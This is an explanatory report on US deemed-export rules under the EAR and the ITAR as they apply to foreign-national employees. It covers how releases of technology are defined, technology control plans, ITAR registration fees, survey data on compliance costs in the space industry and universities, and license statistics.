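# What export controls on foreign-national staff cost defense firms, technology firms and AI labs

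## How access by a foreign national becomes an export

Export controls are laws that require a company to get government permission before it sends certain goods, software or know-how abroad. In the United States, when a company shows controlled technology to a foreign national in its own American office, the law also counts that as an export to the person's country. This is usually called a deemed export, and the company may need a license first.

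The rule turns a routine decision about who gets access to which folder into a licensing decision. Defense and semiconductor firms have long had to organize work around it. The issue is newer for AI labs. A January 2025 rule put export controls on model weights, the numerical values an AI model learns in training, and in June 2026 the government issued an order against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The cost of such controls depends on whom they cover, and a few definitions determine that.

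### Two sets of regulations

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian technology that also has military uses, as well as much ordinary commerce. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover defense articles and related services and technical data. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers those.

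Anything that the State Department controls exclusively falls outside the EAR, so a firm has to settle early which agency it is dealing with. Under *22 CFR Part 120*, which holds the ITAR's definitions, the answer depends mainly on whether the item fits an entry on the U.S. Munitions List. Military or civilian use after export does not decide the matter by itself. A firm in doubt can ask DDTC for a determination. DDTC must give a preliminary response within 10 working days, and if it has not made a final determination after 45 days, the firm may ask for faster handling.

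Under the EAR, a firm may employ any foreign national who has the right to work in the United States, and needs a license only for what it then shows that person, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. BIS says it controls this because nothing discloses design know-how more effectively than working side by side in a laboratory or on a production floor.

### Technology and its release

"Technology" in the EAR means information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. This clearly includes the design files for a controlled chip, but usually not a general description of what the chip does, because the EAR exclude non-proprietary system descriptions. Information required for a controlled product stays controlled even when an engineer applies it to a less sensitive one.

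Software gets split. Under BIS's *Part 734*, the part of the EAR that sets their scope, releasing source code to a foreign person inside the United States is an export, and releasing object code is not. Source code is the program as programmers write it; object code is the compiled version that a computer runs. So a foreign engineer can run a controlled simulation program at her desk without a deemed export of the program, while reading its source code may take a license. (Encryption software has a separate definition of export, which covers sending it abroad or handing it to a foreign embassy or affiliate.)

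The ITAR use a single term, "technical data", for information required to design, build, test, operate, repair or modify a defense article and for software directly related to one. They also treat training a foreign colleague in the design or repair of a defense article as a "defense service", and the firm needs the State Department's approval for it even if it shares no documents.

Access becomes an export when a "release" occurs. Both sets of regulations describe the same two basic kinds of release. A foreign person inspects an item and the inspection reveals the technology, or people exchange the technology in speech or writing. Either can easily happen during ordinary work. Mondaq's *New Guidance For Foreign Employee Export License Applications* lists meetings, screen sharing, network drives, drawings, manuals, emails and phone calls, and Boston College's *Key Definitions* adds demonstrations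 and site visits.

The word "reveals" somewhat limits what counts as a release. A visitor who walks past a closed machine learns nothing about how to build it, so under this wording there is no release. The same reading would seem to protect a firm whose foreign employee could have opened a file on a shared drive but never did. Relying on that defense would be risky, since the firm would have to prove from its access logs that nobody opened the file.

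The ITAR and the EAR each have their own provisions for passwords and decryption keys. Under the ITAR, a firm needs authorization to give a foreign person a key or password that can open encrypted technical data, whether or not the person ever uses it. The EAR require authorization only when the firm hands over the key or password with "knowledge" that an unlicensed release would result. Most of the EAR's wording on release dates from 2016. Whether letting someone query an AI model counts as a release under that wording is a separate question.

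### Whether the item is controlled

A firm then asks, in order, whether the item is controlled, whether the person is foreign, which country counts as the destination, whether an export to that country needs a license, and whether an exception applies. Many cases end at the first question because the item is not controlled.

Under the EAR, the firm looks for the item on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a code that shows which controls apply. Chip-design technology, for instance, can fall under 3E001 or 3E002. Items subject to the EAR but not on the list are called EAR99 and rarely need a license.

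The EAR does not control published technology or software, meaning anything the public can get and pass on without restriction, through a library, an open conference, a subscription anyone can buy or a public website. An author can also send an unpublished manuscript to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers without a license if she intends the information to become public on acceptance. Some encryption software remains controlled even when published, as do files that would let a machine tool produce a firearm.

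The ITAR's equivalent, "public domain", is narrower. It includes information that people can buy at newsstands and bookstores, read in public libraries or hear at open conferences in the United States. Information released to the public in any other way qualifies only after the responsible government department approves the release. A defense firm is therefore unlikely to free its drawings from the ITAR by posting them online without approval.

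For employers of scientists, the most important exclusion is fundamental research. BIS defines it as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Technology or software that comes out of such research and that the researchers intend to publish is not subject to the EAR. The exclusion still applies after a short prepublication review if the review's sole purpose is to protect patent rights or to let a sponsor check that the paper does not accidentally reveal the sponsor's confidential information.

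That definition is not limited to universities, so a corporate laboratory can qualify. But the exclusion ends once the company decides to keep the results proprietary, and the EAR then apply to any work otherwise within their scope. The exclusion also does not cover the inputs to the research. If a company gives a university confidential technology for a joint project under a non-disclosure agreement, showing that technology to a foreign student may need a license, even if the university publishes its own findings openly.

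The ITAR exclusion for fundamental research covers work at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States, so a company's own laboratory cannot use it. The result for commercial firms is much the same under the EAR, because they usually do not publish their valuable engineering work.

### Who counts as a foreign person

Under both regimes, an individual is a foreign person unless they are a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a green-card holder) or a protected individual, a category that includes refugees and people with asylum. Visa holders of every kind are foreign persons, including students, diplomats, tourists and engineers who have worked in the country for ten years on temporary visas. Visa holders who apply for a green card remain foreign persons until the government grants it.

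A firm first determines whether an employee is a foreign person, and considers the employee's country only if the answer is yes. A citizen of China with a green card is not a foreign person, so a firm may show that employee ITAR technical data without an export license, though a contract or a security clearance may impose its own limits. A British engineer on a work visa is a foreign person, and the firm needs authorization to share the same data.

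### Which country counts

Under the EAR, a release counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. BIS gives the example of an Indian national who acquires permanent residency in the United Kingdom. Releases to him count as exports to the United Kingdom, even if he later comes to work in the United States, as long as he keeps his permanent residency there. The same is true if he becomes a British citizen and keeps his Indian passport. If his status is unclear, BIS looks at where his family, professional, financial and employment ties are strongest.

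The test is mechanical, so it can also work against an employee. A Canadian who later became a permanent resident of China would count as Chinese.

Under the ITAR, a release counts as an export to every country in which the person "has held or holds citizenship", including former citizenships, and to every country where the person holds permanent residency. In February 2022, the State Department proposed counting only current citizenships and residencies. The law firm WSGR gave the example of a citizen of Haiti who later becomes a citizen of Canada. The EAR treat this person as Canadian, while the ITAR treat the person as both Canadian and Haitian. Under the proposal, the person could have become solely Canadian for the ITAR by renouncing Haitian citizenship. The firm welcomed the idea, partly because asking employees about past nationality can break anti-discrimination law in Australia,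 Canada and the European Union. The definition in *22 CFR Part 120* still has the older wording.

Compliance offices sometimes use birthplace as a shortcut for citizenship, which is what the regulation considers. For example, Mississippi State University's guidance page for researchers, *What is the difference, between how the EAR and ITAR define foreign*, counts a French-born permanent resident of Canada as both Canadian and French. Birthplace and citizenship usually match, but a firm that relies on birthplace alone will sometimes misclassify someone.

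### Whether that country needs a license, and whether an exception applies

Once a firm subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) has determined which country a foreign national counts as from, it checks whether it would need a license to send the technology there. If not, it can show the technology to that person in its own office without a license. The answer depends on the technology's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and the reasons for control behind it, such as national security, missile technology or nuclear proliferation. For example, a firm might need a license to share technology under one ECCN with an Iranian but not with a German.

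Whether a foreign national's access requires a license can also change. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes an interim final rule, effective November 19, 2026, in which BIS replaced a worldwide license requirement on advanced AI chips and their associated technology with more targeted requirements. A firm that designs such chips has to review its earlier conclusions each time the rules change.

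Whether a firm needs a license can also depend on the foreign national's employer. BIS keeps an Entity List of organizations to which exports need a license, often for items that could otherwise go to the same country without one. If a firm hires an Indian engineer who used to work for a listed Indian organization, only the normal rules for India apply. But if the engineer is on sabbatical from that organization, BIS treats a release of technology to him as a release to the organization, so the firm needs a license even for technology it could share with other Indian nationals without one.

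Under the ITAR, a firm needs DDTC's approval before any export of technical data, whatever the country, unless an exemption covers it. Even a national of a close ally therefore needs an authorization. The country does affect whether the application succeeds. The State Department has a standing policy of denial for some countries, and Mississippi State University's *Are foreign nationals who are citizens of Cuba, Iran, Syria, North Korea* lists China among them and tells researchers that the department would not grant a license. The list can change, so a firm needs the current one on the day it hires. The law firm Crowell & Moring reported a final rule of September 18, 2026 that clarified the policy-of-denial provisions.

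License exceptions under the EAR let an export go ahead without an individual license if it meets set conditions. Some require paperwork, such as the written assurance an exporter must obtain before using the exception called TSR. BIS has also at times exempted deemed exports from a new control to avoid stopping research already under way. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* describes a rule covering quantum and other items that excluded some deemed exports and allowed others under a general license, provided firms reported to BIS every year. Annual reporting is a much lighter burden than an application for each employee, which suggests that a new control's effect on staff access depends a good deal on how BIS drafts the exclusions.

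### Encrypted files

Under both regimes, storing or sending controlled data does not count as an export if the data is encrypted and meets certain other conditions. The EAR requires the data to be unclassified and encrypted end to end, to a recognized federal standard or something equally effective. The firm must not intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The ITAR sets similar conditions, but it also requires encryption at least comparable in strength to 128-bit AES, a widely used cipher, and bars the firm from sending the data to anyone in a proscribed country.

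Encryption counts as "end to end" only if the data is never readable between the sender and the intended recipient, and no third party has the means to decrypt it. A cloud provider that holds the keys would seem to break the second condition. If both conditions hold, a foreign administrator can copy and back up the files, because the ability to access data in encrypted form is not a release.

Encryption can spare a firm from needing licenses for foreign persons who run its storage, but not for those who design its products. Engineers have to read the files, and a release occurs when a foreign person reads one, wherever the server is and however well the file was encrypted in transit.

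### The license and the visa petition

If no exception applies, the firm asks BIS for a deemed-export license in an application that names the individual. The application guidelines in BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* call for the person's passport and visa details, place of birth, every degree, every job since graduation and any military service, with an explanation for each gap. A letter must state where the person will work, the ECCN of the technology, and how they will use it. On the form, applicants usually enter the dollar value of the transfer as $1 per foreign national. Under the updated guidelines that Mondaq summarizes, applicants also submit separate copies of the identity documents and a technology control plan, which describes how the firm will prevent the employee from accessing other controlled technology.

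A license permits access for a particular job. Under an older set of standard conditions from BIS, each license lasted at most two years, provided that the employee's visa stayed valid. The firm could release only the minimum the employee needed for the role in the application, and had to go back to the government for any further access. The employee had to certify in writing that he or she understood the terms. Chip designers could not receive technology more advanced than the 65-nanometer generation, or any technology for designing or making lithography equipment. The 65-nanometer limit is long out of date, but it shows how a license can permit an employee to take part in some of a design team's work and not the rest.

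Under the ITAR, a firm usually obtains a DSP-5 for a foreign employee. This is the State Department's license for the permanent export of unclassified defense articles and technical data. The alternative is a technical assistance agreement, a DDTC-approved contract under which a US party performs defense services or discloses technical data. An "empowered official" must sign the application for the firm. This official must be a US person with authority over policy or management who understands the liability involved and is free to refuse to sign.

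Employers must also address export controls in immigration paperwork, often before the employee has started. An employer that sponsors a worker for an H-1B visa (the main visa for skilled professionals) or certain other visas files Form I-129 with U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services. The employer certifies on the form that it has reviewed the EAR and the ITAR and either needs no license to release its technology to the worker, or needs one and will withhold the technology until it gets one. To certify this truthfully, the firm must know which technology the job involves, how that technology is classified, and which country the rules treat as the worker's. The duty to get a license is the same for visa categories that don't require the certification.

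### Three engineers on one team

Suppose a chip company hires three engineers for one design team. The first is a German citizen with a green card. The second is an Indian citizen on an H-1B visa who has never held citizenship or permanent residency anywhere else. The third was born a Chinese citizen, later became a Canadian citizen, and is in the United States on a work visa. The team has two projects, a commercial processor under the EAR and a missile-guidance chip on the Munitions List.

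| Engineer | Commercial processor (EAR) | Missile-guidance chip (ITAR) |
|---|---|---|
| German, green card | No license | No license |
| Indian, H-1B | Counts as India: license if this technology needs one for India and no exception applies | Counts as India: needs State's approval |
| Chinese-born Canadian, work visa | Counts as Canada: license unlikely | Counts as Canada and China: State would be expected to refuse |

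The firm needs no country analysis for the German engineer, and keeping her off the missile project because of her passport does not help it comply with export law. For the Indian engineer, the answer depends on how the processor technology is classified. He can start on Monday if the technology needs no license for India. Otherwise, the firm has to find him other work or keep the controlled files away from him while BIS decides.

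The Canadian is the hard case because the two regimes treat her in opposite ways. She is probably easier to place on the processor than her Indian colleague, since few EAR technologies need a license for Canada. On the missile chip, her former Chinese citizenship still counts against her, and only he has a realistic chance of approval. If she becomes a lawful permanent resident of the United States, she stops being a foreign person and can work on both projects without a license.

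## Technology control plans, compliance staff and what firms report spending

If the processor technology needs a license for India, someone at the chip company has to find that out, apply for the license, and set limits on what the Indian engineer can access, all before he starts work. Years later, an investigator may ask for proof that the company enforced those limits.

Firms handle export controls through compliance programs, and most of the spending goes to people. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), a study of the American space industry, found that salaries and outside lawyers made up 64 percent of firms' export compliance costs and training another 17 percent. Software, consultants, insurance and other expenses made up the rest.

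### Finding out what is controlled

A firm has to identify its controlled files before it can restrict access to them. This takes an engineer who understands the item and a specialist who can read the control lists.

Georgia Tech's *Export Review Process Manual* (2024) is a fair example of how an institution divides the work. When an outside sponsor funds a project, a contracting officer opens an export file and the lead researcher completes a certification describing the technology. The university's export office then reads the certification and the statement of work, asks follow-up questions and decides which regulations apply. It also checks the sponsor's contract for publication limits that would rule out the fundamental research exclusion. Sponsors may review their own proprietary information only if the review takes no more than 90 days. Georgia Tech tells researchers to complete the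 certification carefully and warns that they may be personally liable for violations.

When the office is unsure which agency controls an item, it must send DDTC a request explaining what the item does, what it was designed for, who uses it now, whether the market is mostly military, and which military specifications it meets, with brochures and specification sheets attached. Georgia Tech tells its staff to expect about 60 business days to draft a request and 90 or more for DDTC to decide, or roughly seven months in total. This is elapsed time, not hours worked, so the direct cost of one request may be modest. But a cautious firm will treat the item as ITAR-controlled and keep foreign engineers off it for those seven months.

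The firm has to repeat the exercise whenever its engineers change the product or the agencies change the lists.

### What goes into a technology control plan

When a license application has to include a technology control plan, BIS looks for management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. One large space contractor said in the 2007 study that to hire a foreign national it needed an export license, a control plan, special training, changes to its building and computer network, and somebody to escort and monitor the employee.

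Management commitment is nominally the least expensive part of a compliance program, because an executive only has to sign a policy and name the people responsible. Giving those people a budget and the authority to delay a project costs more, and management does not automatically provide either. For *Export Controls*, a 2020 report by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, auditors visited nine universities. One export control officer told them that published examples of universities' violations would help her explain to management why she needed more resources.

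Physical security keeps unlicensed people from seeing or overhearing controlled technology. A firm may put the work in a locked room with a badge reader, turn screens away from the corridor and escort visitors. The room is mostly a one-time expense, while escorting takes up an employee's time whenever an unlicensed person enters the area. A software company needs fewer locked rooms than a missile plant, but it still has to consider who attends design reviews and who can see shared screens.

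Where the controlled technology is mostly files, information security is probably the biggest purchase. The firm needs a separate network, or at least folders and code repositories that only named people can open. Its access system has to record each employee's export status, and somebody has to update that record when a green card arrives or a license expires. Search tools, chat channels and backups need the same access limits, since people can read a controlled drawing in a chat as easily as on the original drive. The firm also has to store the access logs.

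Some institutions build these systems only after a violation. Export Compliance Daily's *Trends in University Disclosures Include Possible Entity List Violations, Biohazards, BIS Says* (2024) describes universities that told BIS they had released controlled technology to foreign nationals without a license. Most had not understood the deemed-export rule. The universities later introduced mandatory training for research staff and students, and systems to track which controlled technologies foreign nationals could access.

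Personnel screening applies the tests of status, country and employer to each recruit or visitor. The best numbers on how thoroughly institutions do this come from Bethany Nelson's annual survey of university export offices, run from the University of Wisconsin-Madison (*2020 Screening Survey Results*, 2020). Of 82 universities, 77 screened at least some applicants for H-1B visas and 69 screened all of them. For international graduate students, 67 screened at least some and only 16 screened all. Many offices save time by checking only people headed for a sensitive project or laboratory, which is risky unless someone reliably flags those projects.

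The main cost of training is the working time it takes from engineers, recruiters and managers. BIS posts free training videos on its website, and DDTC runs seminars on the basics of licensing about twice a year. Fifty-four universities in the Wisconsin survey required some export training, and 19 required it of people working under a technology control plan. Others required it of professors who sponsored visa holders, so the burden also falls on American colleagues.

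Self-evaluation means auditing a sample of projects to check that the people who had access were those the license or the plan allowed. The firm therefore has to keep its classification decisions, licenses, signed acknowledgments, training lists and logs where an auditor can find them. BIS supplies checklists for each of the eight elements it recommends for a full compliance program, so a small firm doesn't have to write its own. DDTC has a separate guide with nine elements. GAO criticized that guide for not advising exporters to assess their risks, and DDTC said it had assumed they did so anyway.

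Much of this spending is fixed. Once a firm has built a separate network and written its training for one foreign engineer, the fifth adds much less cost. Each engineer still needs a license, a defined set of files they may access, and someone to monitor compliance with the license conditions.

### Registration fees

Firms that make or export defense articles also pay the State Department an annual registration fee. The department generally requires registration before it will issue a license, but registration alone does not permit any export.

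The fees went up on January 9, 2025, for the first time since 2008, as Stagg, Friedman and McAllister (2024), in *State Department Finalizes ITAR Registration Fee Increases*, reported. They depend on how many approvals a firm received in a 12-month period that ends 90 days before its registration expires:

| Approvals in the period | Annual fee |
|---|---|
| None, or a new registrant | $3,000 |
| One to five | $4,000 |
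| More than five | $4,000 plus $1,100 for each approval above five |

CustomsMobile's *Registration fees*, a copy of the regulation checked in February 2026, still has the $3,000 figure.

The extra charge for frequent applicants rose most. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Import Export Registration Fees to See Significant Increase* reports a 340 percent increase and says the charge used to start only after ten approvals. That increase implies an earlier rate of $250. A firm with 25 approvals now pays $26,000. If ten of those were licenses for foreign employees, they account for $11,000 of that.

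The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024), which set the new fees, counts approved amendments toward a firm's fee as well as approved licenses, but not denials or returned applications. A firm above the threshold may therefore pay once when it gets a license for a foreign engineer and again when it amends that license to change the engineer's work. The department points out that the law lets it charge for registration and not for each license, though there is little practical difference for a firm that applies often.

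A firm with more than five approvals can ask DDTC to limit its fee to 3 percent of the value of what DDTC approved, with a minimum of $4,000. DDTC also planned a one-year trial of a $500 reduction for registrants with revenue of $300,000 or less, for whom the $3,000 fee is at least 1 percent of revenue. One manufacturer had complained that it did not export and registered only because its large customers insisted. The department replied that such customers sometimes demand registration from suppliers who have no legal duty to register.

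About 14,500 registrants paid the State Department $33.8 million in registration fees in fiscal year 2023, and the department expected its new fees to bring in $67.2 million a year. The new fees average roughly $4,600 per registrant, far less than one compliance officer's salary. A technology company with no defense articles has no reason to register, so it pays no fee.

### What space companies spent

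The most useful figures on total spending are almost twenty years old. Between February and April 2007, BIS surveyed 274 space companies and business units for the Air Force Research Laboratory study, asking for their compliance costs, export staff, sales and license history for 2003 to 2006. Answering was mandatory, but only 202 responded. The ITAR covered most space hardware at the time, so these firms worked under the stricter of the two regimes.

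Together the firms spent an average of $49 million a year on export compliance. The annual cost grew by 37 percent over the period, while foreign sales grew by only 4 percent, from $3.75 billion to $3.9 billion. Compliance costs rose partly because the firms filed 22 percent more ITAR license applications, up from 987 to 1,205.

The number of export control staff rose faster still, from about 150 to about 220, but they made up well under 1 percent of the workforce. For 2006, the reported cost shares and foreign sales imply total spending of about $59 million, or about $270,000 per export specialist. That includes outside lawyers, training and software as well as the specialist's pay.

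Total compliance costs came to between 1 and 2 percent of the firms' foreign sales, but only about a tenth of 1 percent of their total revenue. Exports brought in just 6 to 10.5 percent of revenue, and the firms made most of their money at home, largely from the US government.

Both percentages cover everything the firms reported spending on export compliance, not just the cost of controlling foreign staff. They include licenses to ship satellite parts and fees for Defense Department monitors at meetings with foreign customers. One large contractor put the monitors alone at over $300,000 for an international program. The $49 million therefore overstates what compliance departments spent on controlling foreign employees' access. It may also omit the cost of rebuilding a network or a work area, because BIS's cost categories had no separate line for either. A firm could report those costs only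 under "other", and only if it thought of them as export costs.

### Small exporters pay more per dollar of sales

The study sorted companies by their place in the supply chain. Prime contractors sell whole systems, subcontractors supply them, and commodity suppliers sell parts and materials further down the chain. A company's place in the chain corresponds fairly well to its size, and costs differ greatly between the three groups.

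| | Prime contractors | Subcontractors | Commodity suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average employees per company | 2,002 | 718 | 182 |
| Combined foreign sales, 2006 | $2.8 billion | $995 million | $123 million |
| Compliance cost as a share of foreign sales, 2006 | 1.1% | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| Export control staff per company, 2006 | 4.25 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Share of exports under the ITAR | 87% | 28% | 42% |

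In 2006, commodity suppliers paid seven times as much per dollar of foreign sales to comply with export controls as prime contractors did, and between four and nine times as much in the three years before. Fixed costs explain the gap better than stricter rules do, since a company needs somebody who understands the rules whether it exports $1 million or $100 million. Prime contractors had by far the largest share of exports under the ITAR of any group and still had the lowest relative cost.

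Staffing figures, which don't depend on sales, show the same pattern. Export specialists made up about 0.2 percent of an average prime contractor's workforce and about 0.7 percent of an average commodity supplier's. The second figure somewhat overstates the difference, because the staffing averages must leave out companies with no export staff. Even at 1.2 people each, 202 companies would have employed 242, more than BIS counted in total. Most small companies had no specialist and hired expertise when they needed it.

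The evidence is weaker on how a single company's relative cost changes as it grows, because BIS compared different companies over four years and did not follow small ones as they became large. Measuring cost against foreign sales also exaggerates the gap for suppliers that export very little, since even a small program costs a large share of very small sales. Relative cost does seem to fall with the scale of a firm's controlled business. It is less clear whether it falls with total revenue, because a very large company with one small controlled project still has to build most of a compliance program for it.

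The Bureau of Industry and Security ran a second, much larger survey for its *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), collecting 3,780 responses from companies, universities, non-profits and government agencies between June 2012 and April 2013. It asked about lost sales and eight kinds of harm from export controls, but not about compliance spending, so it does not update the 2007 percentages. It does give a better idea of who bears the cost. Of the respondents, 995 had used the export control system for space products since 2009, and 519 of those were small businesses. Use was much more common among very large organizations (47 percent) than among very small ones (18 percent).

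That helps explain why slides by Chris Nelson, a BIS analyst on the project, list export controls among the problems that more often affected larger respondents. Larger organizations were more likely to deal with the controls at all. Many companies told BIS that small firms often left the licensing to a bigger customer, and the work then shows up in that customer's budget. Small firms that did export themselves still faced the steep relative costs that the 2007 study found.

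BIS found that 118 respondents reported harm from export controls but were not using the system, and it suspected that bad experiences had driven some of them away. A medium-sized company said it kept munitions-list items out of its export range to avoid ITAR compliance costs. A firm like that reports no compliance spending. If the companies with the highest compliance costs relative to sales are the most likely to stop exporting, surveys of current exporters understate what the rules would cost a typical small firm.

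### Universities

Universities ship few products, so their compliance office costs reflect the cost of controlling people's access more closely than firms' costs do. BIS reported in 2014 that of the 46 universities in its survey that used the export control system, only eight manufactured anything on the survey's product list. BIS thought the universities were most likely to encounter the rules through foreign students and professors.

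Their offices are small. Seventy-nine universities told Bethany Nelson in 2020 how many people they assigned to export controls:

| Full-time posts | Universities |
|---|---|
| Less than half | 16 |
| Half to just under one | 10 |
| One | 20 |
| More than one, up to two | 23 |
| Three | 6 |
| More than three | 4 |

So 46 of the 79 had one full-time post or less. Some said they had paused plans to hire more people because their funding was uncertain. A third of the schools reported exactly one post the year before, in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *2019 Conference Survey Results* (2019). Universities that answer these surveys already have someone who deals with export controls, so universities as a whole may well have fewer such staff.

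A commercial benchmark is consistent with this, though it is a weak source. The publisher's undated summary of Primary Research Group's *US Export Controls Compliance Practices Benchmarks for Higher Education* gives an average of 1,560 staff hours per institution and a median of 1,850, compared with about 2,080 hours in a full-time year. The summary's percentages, such as 27.27 percent of institutions using an outside attorney, would fit a sample of only 22.

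One post is still a poor guide to the staff a company would need. Georgia Tech says that exclusions for education, fundamental research and public information cover most of its work, while a company that keeps its designs secret has to control far more of what its engineers do every day. But university export officers also have other duties. Export Compliance Daily (2020) reported that their association faulted GAO for overlooking the Energy Department's nuclear rules and the Treasury's sanctions, which the same officers administer.

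Small offices also leave work undone. One university in the Wisconsin survey said it reviewed grants from military funders but lacked the capacity to check all its grants for export control issues. Another required screening of every foreign shipment but admitted it could not make sure this happened. Low staffing at such places partly reflects risk they have accepted, knowingly or not.

Officials at six of the nine universities GAO visited said they sometimes had difficulty applying federal guidance, which they saw as written for industry. DDTC made three site visits to universities from 2015 through 2019, and BIS's exporter services office made two from 2013 through 2019. Export officers therefore relied on one another, through their association's conference and email list, to interpret the rules. GAO still found robust practices in four areas at most of the nine universities, according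 to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *Export Control Compliance at University* (2020).

The dollar figure that universities cite most readily is for federal rules on disclosing researchers' foreign ties and outside support, not for export controls. *Research Security and the Cost of Compliance* (2022) reports that the average projected cost of these then-new rules could exceed $250,000 a year. It draws on a survey by the Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), an association of research universities, of 25 member institutions, most of them with academic medical centers. The survey does suggest what happens when the government adds a screening duty to a research institution, because the money went on similar things: new hires, existing staff moved to new duties, computer systems, training and lawyers. COGR also counted the value of the work that reassigned staff would otherwise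 have done, which the space industry figures do not separately show.

A university whose overhead already exceeds the government cap has to pay for any new compliance post itself. A speaker at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025) said that institutions with less than $50 million in federal grants had actual overhead of 76 percent, while the cap averaged 61.5 percent.

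### Costs outside the compliance budget

All these figures depend on what an organization counts as compliance. An export officer's salary clearly counts, but the afternoon a chip designer spends explaining a circuit to that officer usually does not, nor does the time of a manager who has to hold a meeting twice because one engineer is not allowed to attend the first. Under Georgia Tech's procedure, for example, every sponsored project that goes through export review takes time from its lead researcher, who is likely to be the most expensive person on the project.

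None of these surveys measured the time engineers spend dealing with export restrictions, so the omission could be large or small. That time could differ greatly between two companies with identical compliance staffing. Designers may rarely think about export rules if their company keeps its two controlled projects in a separate building, but the restrictions would constantly interrupt work at a company where everybody shares the same code and discusses it all day.

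The costs of projects that never start are even harder to trace. In BIS's 2014 survey, 28 percent of the universities that used export controls had altered their research and development spending because of them, compared with 9 percent of companies. Many universities had passed up projects because of limits on working with foreign universities or on participation by people who were not US citizens. One company had split into two subsidiaries to handle restricted sales, and reported that this made the business more complicated and more expensive to run.

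Indirect costs such as lost sales can far exceed the compliance budget. The companies in the 2007 study attributed $588 million a year in lost foreign sales to ITAR licensing, twelve times their spending on compliance. In the 2014 survey, about a third of the organizations using the system reported lost opportunities, which BIS added up to between $988 million and $2 billion over four years. The companies made these estimates themselves, and many of them wanted looser rules. The lost profit was also much smaller than the lost sales, because most of the revenue would have been spent on making the products. These figures cover sales abroad rather than staff at home, and nobody asked the firms for a similar dollar estimate for the engineers they had not hired.

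BIS asked in 2007 whether export rules had complicated hiring, and the answers suggest that they had. "After several experiences, we do not hire foreign nationals," one prime contractor wrote, adding that the policy seriously hurt its recruiting because qualified Americans were so scarce. The contractor that listed the building and network changes said it seldom hired foreign nationals unless it needed a highly specialized skill it could not find in a US citizen. These policies kept both companies' compliance costs down but left them with fewer candidates, and perhaps with vacancies that stayed open longer.

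None of the 202 respondents reported laying anyone off because of export controls. The controls affected earlier decisions about whom firms interviewed and whom professors invited. One university in the 2020 Wisconsin survey described a professor who withdrew an invitation to a student from a restricted institution after learning what the monitoring would involve.

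## License records: how many, how long and at what official cost

A firm that hires a foreign national for controlled work may have to apply for a license. Government records show how many people these applications have covered and roughly how long they take. However, the detailed figures on people are old, and the recent figures on waiting times combine applications for employees with applications to ship goods.

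### From application to license

Under Bureau of Industry and Security guidelines, the employer's letter accompanying a license application explains which products and processes the employee will work on, what improvements the firm hopes to gain, and how the employee will interact with colleagues who have controlled knowledge. It also has to mention any transfer to another site that the firm expects during the license period. The employer may also argue that the candidate has unusual skills. An application can name several people, and one person may need several licenses if the firm wants to share several technologies.

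BIS then consults other departments, whose roles GAO described in a 2011 audit of deemed exports. The State Department's nonproliferation bureau considers whether the technology could end up in weapons programs. A Defense Department office looks at technical, policy and intelligence concerns, and can pass the application to the armed services or ask the Defense Intelligence Agency about the person. The Energy Department takes nuclear cases and some others, and relies mainly on its national laboratories to assess them. The FBI checks its records if Commerce asks.

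Each reviewing department can recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. If the departments disagree, the case goes to an interagency Operating Committee and then, if necessary, to a committee of assistant secretaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* lists 614 cases before the Operating Committee, of which only 45 went on to the assistant secretaries. The bureau processed 37,943 applications of all kinds that year.

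BIS's stated policy is to approve a deemed-export application if the licensing rules for the person's home country allow it, the risk of diversion is acceptable, and the employer agrees to the license conditions. Almost every license has conditions. Besides the two-year limit and the 65-nanometer ceiling for chip designers, the older standard set of conditions requires the employer to record when the employee changes visa status, gets a green card or leaves. The employer must also write procedures for limiting access and send BIS a copy.

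The conditions for chip designers bar access to radiation-hardened circuits, compound semiconductors such as gallium arsenide, and "neutral network technology", presumably a misprint for neural networks. Designers may receive manufacturing know-how only as needed to coordinate circuit layout with the process engineers.

Under a two-year limit, an engineer who spends six years on an H-1B visa needs three licenses in a row. A promotion or a new project can require another application. The limit may be different today, since the conditions are old and BIS also tells applicants to request a period that matches the visa.

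### How many people get licenses

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes its deemed-export statistics separately from its annual reports. Its *Deemed Export Licensing Archive* lists editions back to 2014, and the latest edition on its website covers 2018 to 2022. GAO's figures stop at fiscal year 2009, but GAO counted people and compared their number with the number of foreign engineers and scientists the government admitted to work.

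For 13 countries that GAO treated as countries of concern, the numbers were:

| Fiscal year | People covered by deemed-export licenses | H-1B approvals in high-technology fields |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 655 | 165,804 |
| 2005 | 375 | 156,969 |
| 2006 | 452 | 185,243 |
| 2007 | 556 | 204,095 |
| 2008 | 572 | 193,821 |
| 2009 | 568 | 142,758 |

The six-year totals are 3,178 people with licenses and about 1.05 million visa approvals, or roughly three licensed people for every thousand visas. Nationals of all other countries bring the licensed total to 3,985, an average of about 660 a year across the United States.

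Licensing rates varied widely by nationality. Nationals of one country made up 55 percent of everyone with a license. They received about 149,000 of the visas, and 2,184 of them had licenses, or about one person for every 68 visas. Nationals of another country received 818,000 visas, but only 444 had licenses, or about one for every 1,800. The public version of the audit doesn't name either country, but the second is very likely India, since Indians receive most H-1B visas, and the first is probably China.

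In fiscal year 2002 the Bureau of Industry and Security approved 777 licenses for China, of which about 310 (40 percent) were for deemed exports. A firm that employs many Chinese engineers may therefore have a much larger licensing burden than a firm of the same size that employs mostly Indian engineers.

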